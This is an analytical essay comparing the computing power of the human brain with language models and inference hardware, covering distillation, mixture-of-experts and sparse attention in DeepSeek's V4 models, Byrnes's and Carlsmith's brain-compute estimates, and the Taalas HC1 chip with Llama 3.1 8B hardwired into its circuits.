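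The pair also argued that a FLOP is no longer the same thing on every chip. Their example is a chip from FuriosaAI, whose basic operation does more computation for each unit of data than a GPU's matrix multiplication. But multiplying two numbers at a given precision is the same arithmetic on both chips. The chips differ in how often they have to fetch data, which affects time and energy. A network's 2*N* FLOP per token is the same on any chip that runs the network in the ordinary way.

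### Cost and capability

The evidence on latency, price and energy counts against FLOP as a measure of the time, money and energy a network uses. But Erdil's answer to Max H relied on capability, which FLOP measures better, even in the study with the 3.5-fold differences in latency. In that study, Bian and colleagues used small language models to predict the error of larger ones from only the number of parameters and training tokens, which together determine training compute. The predictions accounted for 98.95% of the variation in error. Adding the shape of the network (the ratio of its width to its number of layers) raised this to 99.82%. Shape greatly affected speed but had very little effect on how well the models predicted text. This supports Erdil's regularity within narrow limits, because the largest of these models had only about a billion parameters and the study also found that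 models with similar error can differ on practical tasks.

Some objections do count against FLOP as a measure of capability. Dehghani and colleagues found that a deeper image network was more accurate than a wider one at equal FLOP. Among the language models they compared, the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, also had better quality than a standard transformer for the same number of FLOP. Design therefore affects how capable a network is for a given amount of computation, even among closely related networks.

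The distinction between how much compute is enough and how much is required is a bigger problem for judging capability, because the brain is not similar in design to any of these networks. Researchers can train several networks of one design, vary the compute and plot the results. They can't do this with human brains, so they have no comparable curve on which to place 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

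## The case that software can remove most of the compute

Max H's suggestion that another process could do the same job with much less arithmetic is hard to test on brains but easy to test on language models, because developers are always trying to make their models cheaper to run and some of them publish what they did. The arithmetic in an answer is the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so better software can reduce either one. Some methods make an answer cheaper or faster while the operation count stays the same or even rises, so they don't support Max H's argument about FLOP.

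### Fewer operations per token

Running a smaller model takes fewer FLOP per token but usually gives worse answers. Distillation recovers some of the lost quality by training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger or better one (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher writes, such as worked solutions to maths problems, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information. If a training text reads "the cat sat on the mat", ordinary training rewards only "mat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "rug" is nearly as good and "moon" is not.

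*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained partly in this way. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. A single student model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards those of the specialists, which corrects the student's own mistakes. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and the smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion, so Pro does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek reports that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks if it has a larger thinking budget, but scores lower on tests of knowledge and trails on the hardest agent tasks. The extra thinking generates more tokens, which reduces the saving. Both models were distilled, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

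In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, proposed that distillation is the main reason the inference compute needed for a given quality has been falling. Small models learn from the biggest ones, so they improve as the biggest ones do. Byrnes said that he had no experience training language models.

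A mixture-of-experts model cuts the arithmetic without cutting the number of parameters. Each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, in place of large matrices. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Some shared experts also process every token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3%. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter, would need about 33 times as much arithmetic per token.

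A dense model of the same total size would probably be more capable than the mixture, so the saving at fixed capability is less than 33-fold. Byrnes puts the gain in efficiency over a dense model of equal capability at about twofold, or perhaps threefold for DeepSeek's highly tuned version. The unused parameters also have to stay in memory, and even at 4 bits each, the model's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so each expert processes only a small share of the batch. Erdil's break-even point of about 300 users is for a model in which every token uses every parameter. If only one parameter in 33 is active and the router spreads the work evenly, a chip needs roughly 10,000 users before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

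*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, September 2026) makes the strongest claim of a cut in operations without a loss of capability. According to DeepSeek, the new model matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones, when both are compared as base models, before the later stages of training that turn them into assistants. The quarter is an average for a task that reads and writes equal numbers of tokens. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion, so the reduction is about sixfold for reading and threefold for writing.

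DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It credits the results to better training data as well as the new design. It also trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, against 33 trillion for V4-Pro, and the extra tokens alone would improve a small model. The fourfold figure therefore reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two models and can't be attributed to any single method in the list.

V4.1-Flash takes less compute to read a token than to write one because DeepSeek changed how prompt tokens pass through its 40 layers. In an ordinary transformer, a prompt token has to go through every layer, because each layer stores its own record of the token for use in processing later tokens. DeepSeek computes the records for layers 21 to 40 directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the top half of the network. This almost halves the arithmetic for reading, which is a large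 saving for agents because they read far more than they write.

Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's version merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens into fewer, compressed ones. A scoring step that takes little compute then picks the compressed records that look most relevant, and the model makes its full comparison only with those and a short window of recent tokens. In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the FLOP per token of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash uses 10%. When a text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per written token rises by only a quarter.

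Those figures overstate the fall in the number of operations if the newer models also use lower-precision numbers, because DeepSeek weights its count of operations by precision. In the V4.1-Flash comparison, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The saving also depends on the length of the text, because attention accounts for most of the arithmetic only in very long texts. Sparse attention therefore saves a lot of compute when an agent reads a large code base, but almost none when someone asks a short question.

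### Fewer tokens per task

A model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens that the user never needs to see. Developers can train it to write fewer by rewarding correct answers and penalizing length. They can also collect answers that the model, or another one, reached after long reasoning, and train the model to give those answers directly. Anthropic made the reasoning of its Claude models much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

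Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million tokens to reach about the same score, or 8.6 times fewer.

The cost fell by only about a factor of three, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much as one of o4-mini's. Price is a poor guide to FLOP because it includes the seller's margin, but a larger model would explain some of the difference. Epoch AI notes that models have been getting better at solving problems within a single forward pass, and that this may require more parameters. If so, the extra compute per token offsets some of the saving from using fewer tokens. V4-Flash does the reverse, using fewer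 FLOP per pass but more passes. Multiplying the best published reduction in FLOP per token by the best published reduction in tokens will therefore usually give a total reduction that no actual model has achieved.

### Cheaper or faster without fewer operations

Storing parameters in fewer bits, which accounted for the fall in Erdil's prices for Llama 3, does not change the number of operations. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4 models in 4 bits and applies the rounding during part of training so that the network adapts to it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the benefit is in memory. Future chips could in theory do that multiplication a third more efficiently.

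Compressing the stored context reduces memory traffic for long texts. In V4.1-Flash, several layers share one set of records, and each record uses 4-bit numbers, which brings the main store down to 890 bytes per token. That is about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. For 100,000 tokens of text, V4.1-Flash stores 89 megabytes plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens, while the much smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores 13 gigabytes.

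Speculative decoding increases speed but adds arithmetic, because a large model checks tokens that a small one has drafted. The large model discards everything after the first token it rejects, so the speedup depends on how often the draft is right. V4.1-Flash uses the drafting model's confidence to help schedule the checks. Some engineers draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single continuation, so that one wrong guess doesn't waste the whole draft.

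These methods can interfere with each other. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that a compressed record mixes information from several neighbouring tokens, so it is valid only for the exact text that produced it. Because the branches in a tree of drafts contain different texts, the software has to keep the compressed history consistent with each branch. This problem doesn't arise when every token has its own record.

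### A tenfold cut from two factors

Smaller improvements can combine to produce the tenfold reduction in Erdil's hypothetical about GPT-4. Suppose an old model uses 48 billion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem. By the 2*N* rule, ignoring attention, that takes 2 × 48 billion × 10,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A new model gives equally good answers with 12 billion active parameters and 4,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 12 billion × 4,000 = 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. The total falls by a factor of 10 because the parameters fall by a factor of 4 and the tokens by a factor of 2.5.

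The cut is smaller when the task includes a prompt, because concise reasoning doesn't shorten the material the model has to read.

| Tokens read | Old model | New model | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOP | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 5.7 times |
| 90,000 | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 4.3 times |

If the new model used 8 billion parameters to read and 16 billion to write, as V4.1-Flash does, the reductions would be 7.5, 6.7 and 6.1 times. So published methods can plausibly achieve most of a tenfold reduction on many kinds of task, provided the smaller model can do them with fewer tokens. If it needed twice as many tokens as the old one, as a small model given a larger thinking budget might, the reduction for tasks with almost no prompt would be only twofold.

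### How far the shrinking can go

Some limits follow from arithmetic. A parameter can't take up less than 1 bit, so a developer who has already gone from 16 bits to 4 can gain at most another factor of four. A chip that runs at 17% of its peak, as in Erdil's estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, can speed up at most sixfold. Byrnes expects this kind of engineering to give perhaps a 20-fold gain over a careless first version, and perhaps threefold after some months of improvements, but he doesn't believe the gains can keep multiplying year after year.

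Rounding a model's parameters will probably damage it well before they reach 1 bit each. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only marginal losses from storing the context in 4 bits, in a model that used 4-bit storage during training. That measurement covers one part of one network, so it is weak evidence about parameters stored in 1 or 2 bits, where each has only two or four possible values.

The number of bits also limits how much a model can store. A parameter held in 4 bits can't contain more than 4 bits of information, so V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters could hold at most 142 gigabytes at that precision. A trained network presumably stores less than its maximum, since many of its parameters encode procedures as well as facts, but how much less has to be measured. DeepSeek attributes Flash's lower scores on knowledge to its having fewer parameters.

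The storage limit applies to total parameters, but FLOP depends on the active ones. A model can store a great deal of knowledge in experts that it rarely uses, which requires more memory but not more arithmetic. DeepSeek went further in this direction with V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in a separate memory that the network accesses sparsely. The storage limit is therefore a better argument against running a very capable model on a phone than against running it with few FLOP per token.

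Epoch AI suggests two further limits but doesn't support either with measurements. A model with too few parameters probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developers distil it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more often on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. Benchmarks may hide this, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on them. If so, part of the apparent saving at "fixed capability" comes from a loss of capability that the benchmarks miss. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this, since V4.1-Flash reportedly matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but not on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. But those closed models are much larger and come from other companies, so the comparisons don't test the effect of distillation.

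### Human-level AI on one graphics card

All of these methods reduce the compute that today's kind of network needs. Byrnes expects a much larger reduction from a different kind. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he meant able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. For both estimates, he assumed that researchers would have known how to build such an AI for about three years and would have had time to make it efficient.

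This was far from the usual view. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI that had to meet a lower standard. That is more than 3,000 times what the card can do.

Byrnes starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He follows Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, which gives a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes uses 1, partly because some research suggests that the synapses and branches of a neuron mostly carry out simple logical operations. His estimate is therefore at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is a tenth of Erdil's figure and slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

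Byrnes considers even this figure far too high, because it is the compute needed to imitate neurons. He thinks a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip and reduce the compute by perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he is giving this factor without justification. In late 2025 he added an illustration from the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to do it in real time on a 3 GHz PC, whereas 25 MHz machines in the 1990s ran emulators that were good enough to play the games. Those clock speeds differ by a factor of 120, but the closeness to Byrnes's 100 is a coincidence. The console also differs from the brain in that engineers designed it and could tell which details a game depends on.

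He also borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A network built to play superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. The gap in arithmetic is smaller, because the chess program runs its network on many positions for each move. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

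Eliezer Yudkowsky has gone further, claiming that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level AI for a 286, a processor from 1982. But a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and a critic pointed out that it is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. Byrnes found the objection plausible and didn't defend the claim.

The memory estimate is the weaker half of Byrnes's argument. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could shrink to 100 gigabytes with little loss and would still contain 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any one person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He assigned it to a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read that much 100 times a second.

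In 2024 he raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes said this made little difference to his conclusions, but 100 gigabytes won't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of it would have to be stored in the PC's slower main memory, and the scheme would work only if, as Byrnes suspects, a mind leaves most of what it knows unused at any moment.

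By June 2025 he had extended the claim to training. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that one consumer graphics card would probably be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He expects human-level AI to come from a new learning algorithm rather than from language models. His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, whose workings nobody understands.

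Byrnes doubts that software can bring large gains within a single approach, because he thinks researchers usually get close to the best efficiency an approach allows fairly quickly. He cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale tests of individual innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and the researchers estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Byrnes reads the paper as showing that much of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, a change that matters more as models grow.

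That gives Byrnes a precedent for a new design beating years of small improvements. It is a weaker precedent for an AI on one gaming card, because the transformer's advantage is greatest with enormous amounts of compute. Even if Byrnes is right about the next algorithm, his argument gives no reason to expect that a model like GPT-4 will soon run on a thousandth of the arithmetic.

### Memory traffic and busy synapses

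Jacob Cannell accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second but argued that one RTX 4090 can't read its memory fast enough to process them. A single mind running one step at a time would need to read a new synapse's number from memory for each operation. At about one byte per operation, that requires moving 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and the card can move only 10¹². One brain-sized model would therefore need about 100 cards.

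He added that the brain's connections are sparse, so a card that handles them as full matrices would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. That would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 1,200 cards running at peak speed.

Cannell's 100 cards would supply enough bandwidth but far too little storage. At one byte per synapse, the model takes up 100 terabytes, and 100 cards hold only 2.4 terabytes. Storing all of it would take more than 4,000 cards. Another participant found the same problem with data-centre chips. A cluster with ample arithmetic capacity for a brain had only about 5% of the memory needed.

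Byrnes replied that an AI needn't copy the synapses. If they hold only about 10¹¹ bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit each, a better-organised program could store the same knowledge far more compactly. Cannell agreed that the information content is probably small, but argued that using compact storage requires more arithmetic. For example, a small neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene but has to use all its parameters to compute a single point, while a large table takes up more memory but can look the point up almost at once. He compared the brain to the table and a language model to the small network.

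Byrnes tried to check this against GPT-3. If the brain uses all those synapses to save arithmetic, it should need much less arithmetic than GPT-3 for similar work. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract ideas, at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. That comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times his estimate of 3 × 10¹¹ for a forward and backward pass of GPT-3. But the 6*N* rule gives about 10¹² for both passes, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to about a factor of three. Cannell made a similar correction and noted that the advantage disappears with Byrnes's lower figure for the brain.

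So the check doesn't settle much, and it also treats one pass of GPT-3 as equal to one human thought. Another reader objected that Byrnes's storage estimate assumes a 2022 language model already held all the information that human-level language requires. The reader thinks the hardest part of the question is how much capacity human-level language needs.

Running many copies of the AI together in a batch would help with Cannell's bandwidth problem, but only while the copies are identical. Byrnes thinks a real human-level AI must keep learning while it works, so the copies would become different and each would need its own parameters. He came to think memory bandwidth could be a huge constraint, but he still considered that unlikely and left his probabilities unchanged.

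The AI researcher known as davidad estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, where Byrnes allows about 1. With 10¹⁴ synapses, davidad's figure comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. He thinks each small compartment of a neuron has around ten interacting variables that change about 100 times a second. He argues that such processes can matter for learning even if they are too slow to affect a thought in progress, which is why people often dismiss them.

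davidad said his figure would be a lot lower for inference alone, so it counts mainly against Byrnes's later claim about training. Over 3 × 10⁸ seconds, about ten years of life, davidad's figure gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, and Byrnes's gives 3 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures are judgements about which biological details matter, and davidad noted that his wasn't fully independent of Carlsmith's report, since Carlsmith had interviewed him for it.

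## What FLOP/s means for hardware that can run only one network

Erdil asked Max H whether he would still object to FLOP/s if networks ran on chips that could execute only one architecture. Such chips were hypothetical at the time. In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas announced an even more restricted chip, the HC1, which runs only one particular language model. Its engineers know exactly which network it contains, so its FLOP/s figure is easy to check. Nobody has a comparable description of the brain, so researchers have had to estimate the brain's FLOP/s indirectly.

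### Four ways to estimate the brain's figure

Byrnes took his figure of 1 FLOP per synaptic signal from the range in Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the answer.

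The method he relies on most counts signals between neurons and budgets some arithmetic for each:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{signals per synapse per second} \times \text{FLOP per signal}$$

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 a second. He bases his lower rate mostly on the brain's energy supply. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 signals per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

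The low estimate for the last term is 1 FLOP. A signal crossing a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a program can represent this as one addition. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for how the effect builds up and fades, and leaves some room for mechanisms he may have missed. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷.

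This formula assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic while it is silent. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, most of them for silent synapses. The brain's FLOP/s figure can therefore change by orders of magnitude depending on how a programmer writes the simulation.

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. The compute this takes may not be negligible, even though neurons are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses, because a simulation may have to recompute each neuron's state every millisecond, whether or not it fires. A simple model of a neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in all.

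The biggest uncertainty here is the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. They may process those signals before they reach the cell body. In a simple model, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies a more complicated function to the sum, which takes 1,010 FLOP if the function takes 10. Suppose the dendrites form ten branches, each adding 100 inputs and applying a function of its own. The neuron then takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits this extra work, because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs.

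Beniaguev and colleagues obtained a much higher figure in a 2020 study that Carlsmith discusses. They trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Accurate prediction took seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The team thought a smaller network might also be able to predict the full simulation. Carlsmith adds that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean that the neuron can do whatever the network can. A hurricane, for example, can't do a supercomputer's work, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

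Carlsmith's next method starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. They also depend on how faithful the imitation has to be. Some recent deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. For the million or so cells that connect the eye to the brain, this comes to at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue.

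Landauer's principle can be used to estimate an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Under the principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Anders Sandberg's published limit, which Carlsmith cites, is 1.6 × 10²² because he assumes less energy per bit. Since a FLOP on an ordinary computer erases many bits, Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the maximum number of bits the brain can erase per second, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight. The principle doesn't limit computing steps that erase no bits.

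Carlsmith's last method estimates the brain's FLOP/s from its communication. A standard test for supercomputers measures how many connections in a large graph they can follow per second. AI Impacts estimated that the brain follows 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. In the few computers it compared, this number rose roughly in proportion to FLOP/s, and the same ratio would give the brain about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether the ratio applies to brains, and Carlsmith didn't vet the method.

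### Why people quote 10¹⁵

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The 10¹⁵ figure is usually based on the first judgement. It is also the middle of his 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range on a logarithmic scale, and is consistent with Drexler's estimate from narrow AI tasks.

Carlsmith remarks that it is easier to show that a FLOP/s figure is enough than to show that it is required. He compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would certainly do, but couldn't tell from the steel bridge whether 50,000 would. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no definite answer until someone explains what the number is for. Carlsmith therefore says that 10¹⁵ isn't an estimate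 of the FLOP/s uniquely equivalent to the brain.

He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This assumption is generous for ordinary chips, as the idle GPUs in earlier sections show, but the HC1 comes much closer to meeting it.

### A chip with the model in its circuits

A GPU has to fetch a model's parameters from memory, but the HC1 has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. They are stored in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it prints the chip's wiring. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and also do the multiplication that uses them, but he didn't explain how.

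Fixing the parameters can make multiplication circuits far simpler, because each one always multiplies by the same number, whereas a GPU's multiplier has to accept any two numbers. To multiply a binary whole number by four, for example, a chip only has to route each digit two places to the left, which takes wires but no arithmetic.

The rest of the chip includes ordinary rewritable memory. It stores the intermediate results for each user's text, along with small adjustments to the model called low-rank adapters (LoRAs).

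The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, about the area of an H100, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. If one transistor per parameter is enough, its 8 billion parameters use only 15% of the transistors. The engineer who replied to Erdil in 2024 estimated that giving each of 175 billion parameters its own multiplying circuit would take 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. At the HC1's 8 billion parameters per chip, a model of that size would fit on 22 chips. Much of this difference presumably comes from using fixed, low-precision parameters instead of general multipliers.

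Taalas stores the parameters in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. Bajic concedes in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that this makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in the next generation, HC2. AI Central's *Hardwired* lists power use of about 200 watts for a card with one HC1 and 2,500 watts for a server with ten.

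### How fast it is, and who measured it

Bajic, whose company makes the chip, claims 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, on a test with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports measured speeds of 14,357 to 16,960, depending on conditions.

heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public demonstration. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions and nearly 20,000 when asked what 2 + 2 was. Its speeds came from the demonstration's own display, so they aren't independent measurements. heise online noted at the launch that no third party had published an independent measurement, and in November 2026 the Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* still attributed the figure of 17,000 to Taalas. A proper test would time the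 answers externally and compare their quality with that of the same model on a GPU. The chip is clearly very fast, though, and a speed of 15,000 would lower the FLOP/s figure by only 12%.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026). According to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), it completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs.

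### The chip's FLOP/s

Each token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so for one user at 17,000 tokens per second the HC1 does the equivalent of

$$1.6\times10^{10} \times 17{,}000 \approx 2.7\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

Attention would add about 5% for texts of the length in Taalas's test.

The owner of an HC1 can't use any of this arithmetic for a different calculation. In nearly every multiplication, the factory has fixed one of the numbers, and the network computes the other from the user's text. A datasheet's FLOP/s counts operations where the user supplies both numbers and reads off the result, and by that definition the HC1 has almost no FLOP/s. The figure of 2.7 × 10¹⁴ is still meaningful as the amount of arithmetic a general-purpose computer would have to do each second to run the same network at the same speed. Carlsmith discusses FLOP/s for the brain in the same sense, which doesn't require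 the machine to do floating-point operations internally.

Carlsmith's formula for the brain also applies to the chip, with parameters in place of synapses. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

| | HC1 | Brain, in Carlsmith's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 8 × 10⁹ parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
| Uses of each per second | 17,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
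| FLOP per use | 2 | 1 to 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The chip has at least 12,500 times fewer connections than the brain but uses each one at least 17,000 times as often. Their ranges for total FLOP/s overlap despite their very different designs.

Every number in the chip's column except the speed is public, because Meta published the model. Someone who found an HC1 and had never heard of language models would have to estimate its FLOP/s from the hardware. Simulating its 53 billion transistors at 10 FLOP each, a billion times a second, would take 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about two million times the real figure. Landauer's principle would give a limit more than 200 million times the real figure, since 200 watts could erase over 6 × 10²² bits a second.

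Neuroscientists are in a similar position with the brain. The HC1 therefore lets us separate two complaints in Max H's objection. The first is that nobody can use such hardware for other calculations, which is true but doesn't make its FLOP/s figure meaningless. The second is the lack of a specification, which is more serious and applies only to the brain.

### One very fast user or many slower ones

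According to Nvidia figures cited by heise online, an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) generates about 230 tokens per second for one user of the same Llama model. At that speed it does 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than half a percent of its peak. The HC1 generates tokens 74 times faster than the H200. It is also nearly nine times faster than Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips reach 1,936 tokens per second.

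But a GPU can serve many users at once. If an H100 running the 8-billion-parameter model reached 17% of its peak while generating text, as Erdil estimated for the larger Llama 3 model, it would produce about 10,600 tokens per second across a large batch. With 8-bit arithmetic it might produce twice as many. So the two chips may be roughly equal in total output, and the HC1's 74-fold advantage is mainly in how long one person waits. The HC1 could exceed 17,000 tokens per second if it can work on several users' tokens at the same time in different layers.

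The HC1 still uses less energy. At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens per second, it needs about 0.012 joules per token, while the H100 in this example needs 0.066 at 16-bit precision. The HC1 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about the same as the H100 at peak speed, although the HC1 computes with far fewer bits per number. It uses less energy per token because it reaches this efficiency with one user, while the H100 doesn't come near its peak even with many.

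The delay that Erdil calculated is a limit of GPUs, and a chip that never has to fetch its parameters can avoid it. His figure was 20 milliseconds per token for a 100-layer model on an A100. For Llama, which has 32 layers, his method gives 6.4 milliseconds, 109 times as long as the 59 microseconds the HC1 takes. Even if a GPU did only 64 of the smallest matrix multiplications that Erdil timed, at 4.5 microseconds each, it would need 288 microseconds.

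Erdil's comparison with neurons counted one multiplication as one round of firing. By that standard, the HC1 completes about 1.1 million rounds a second, 11,000 times as many as neurons firing 100 times a second. That ratio is well above the 100 to 2,000 times calculated for the A100, but about 900 times smaller than the ten-million-fold advantage Erdil set out to refute.

### What the figure leaves out

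Four HC1s together do slightly more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but they are clearly not as capable as a person. A single HC1 does almost three times as much arithmetic per second as Byrnes's upper limit for the brain. Yet according to CNX Software, its answers aren't always correct, as one would expect from such a small model.

The HC1's FLOP/s figure is consistent with two explanations of why it is less capable than the brain. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the HC1 can do more arithmetic per second, so the brain must use its arithmetic far better. If the top of Carlsmith's range is right, the HC1 can do only 1/370 as much arithmetic per second as the brain, so we should expect it to be less capable.

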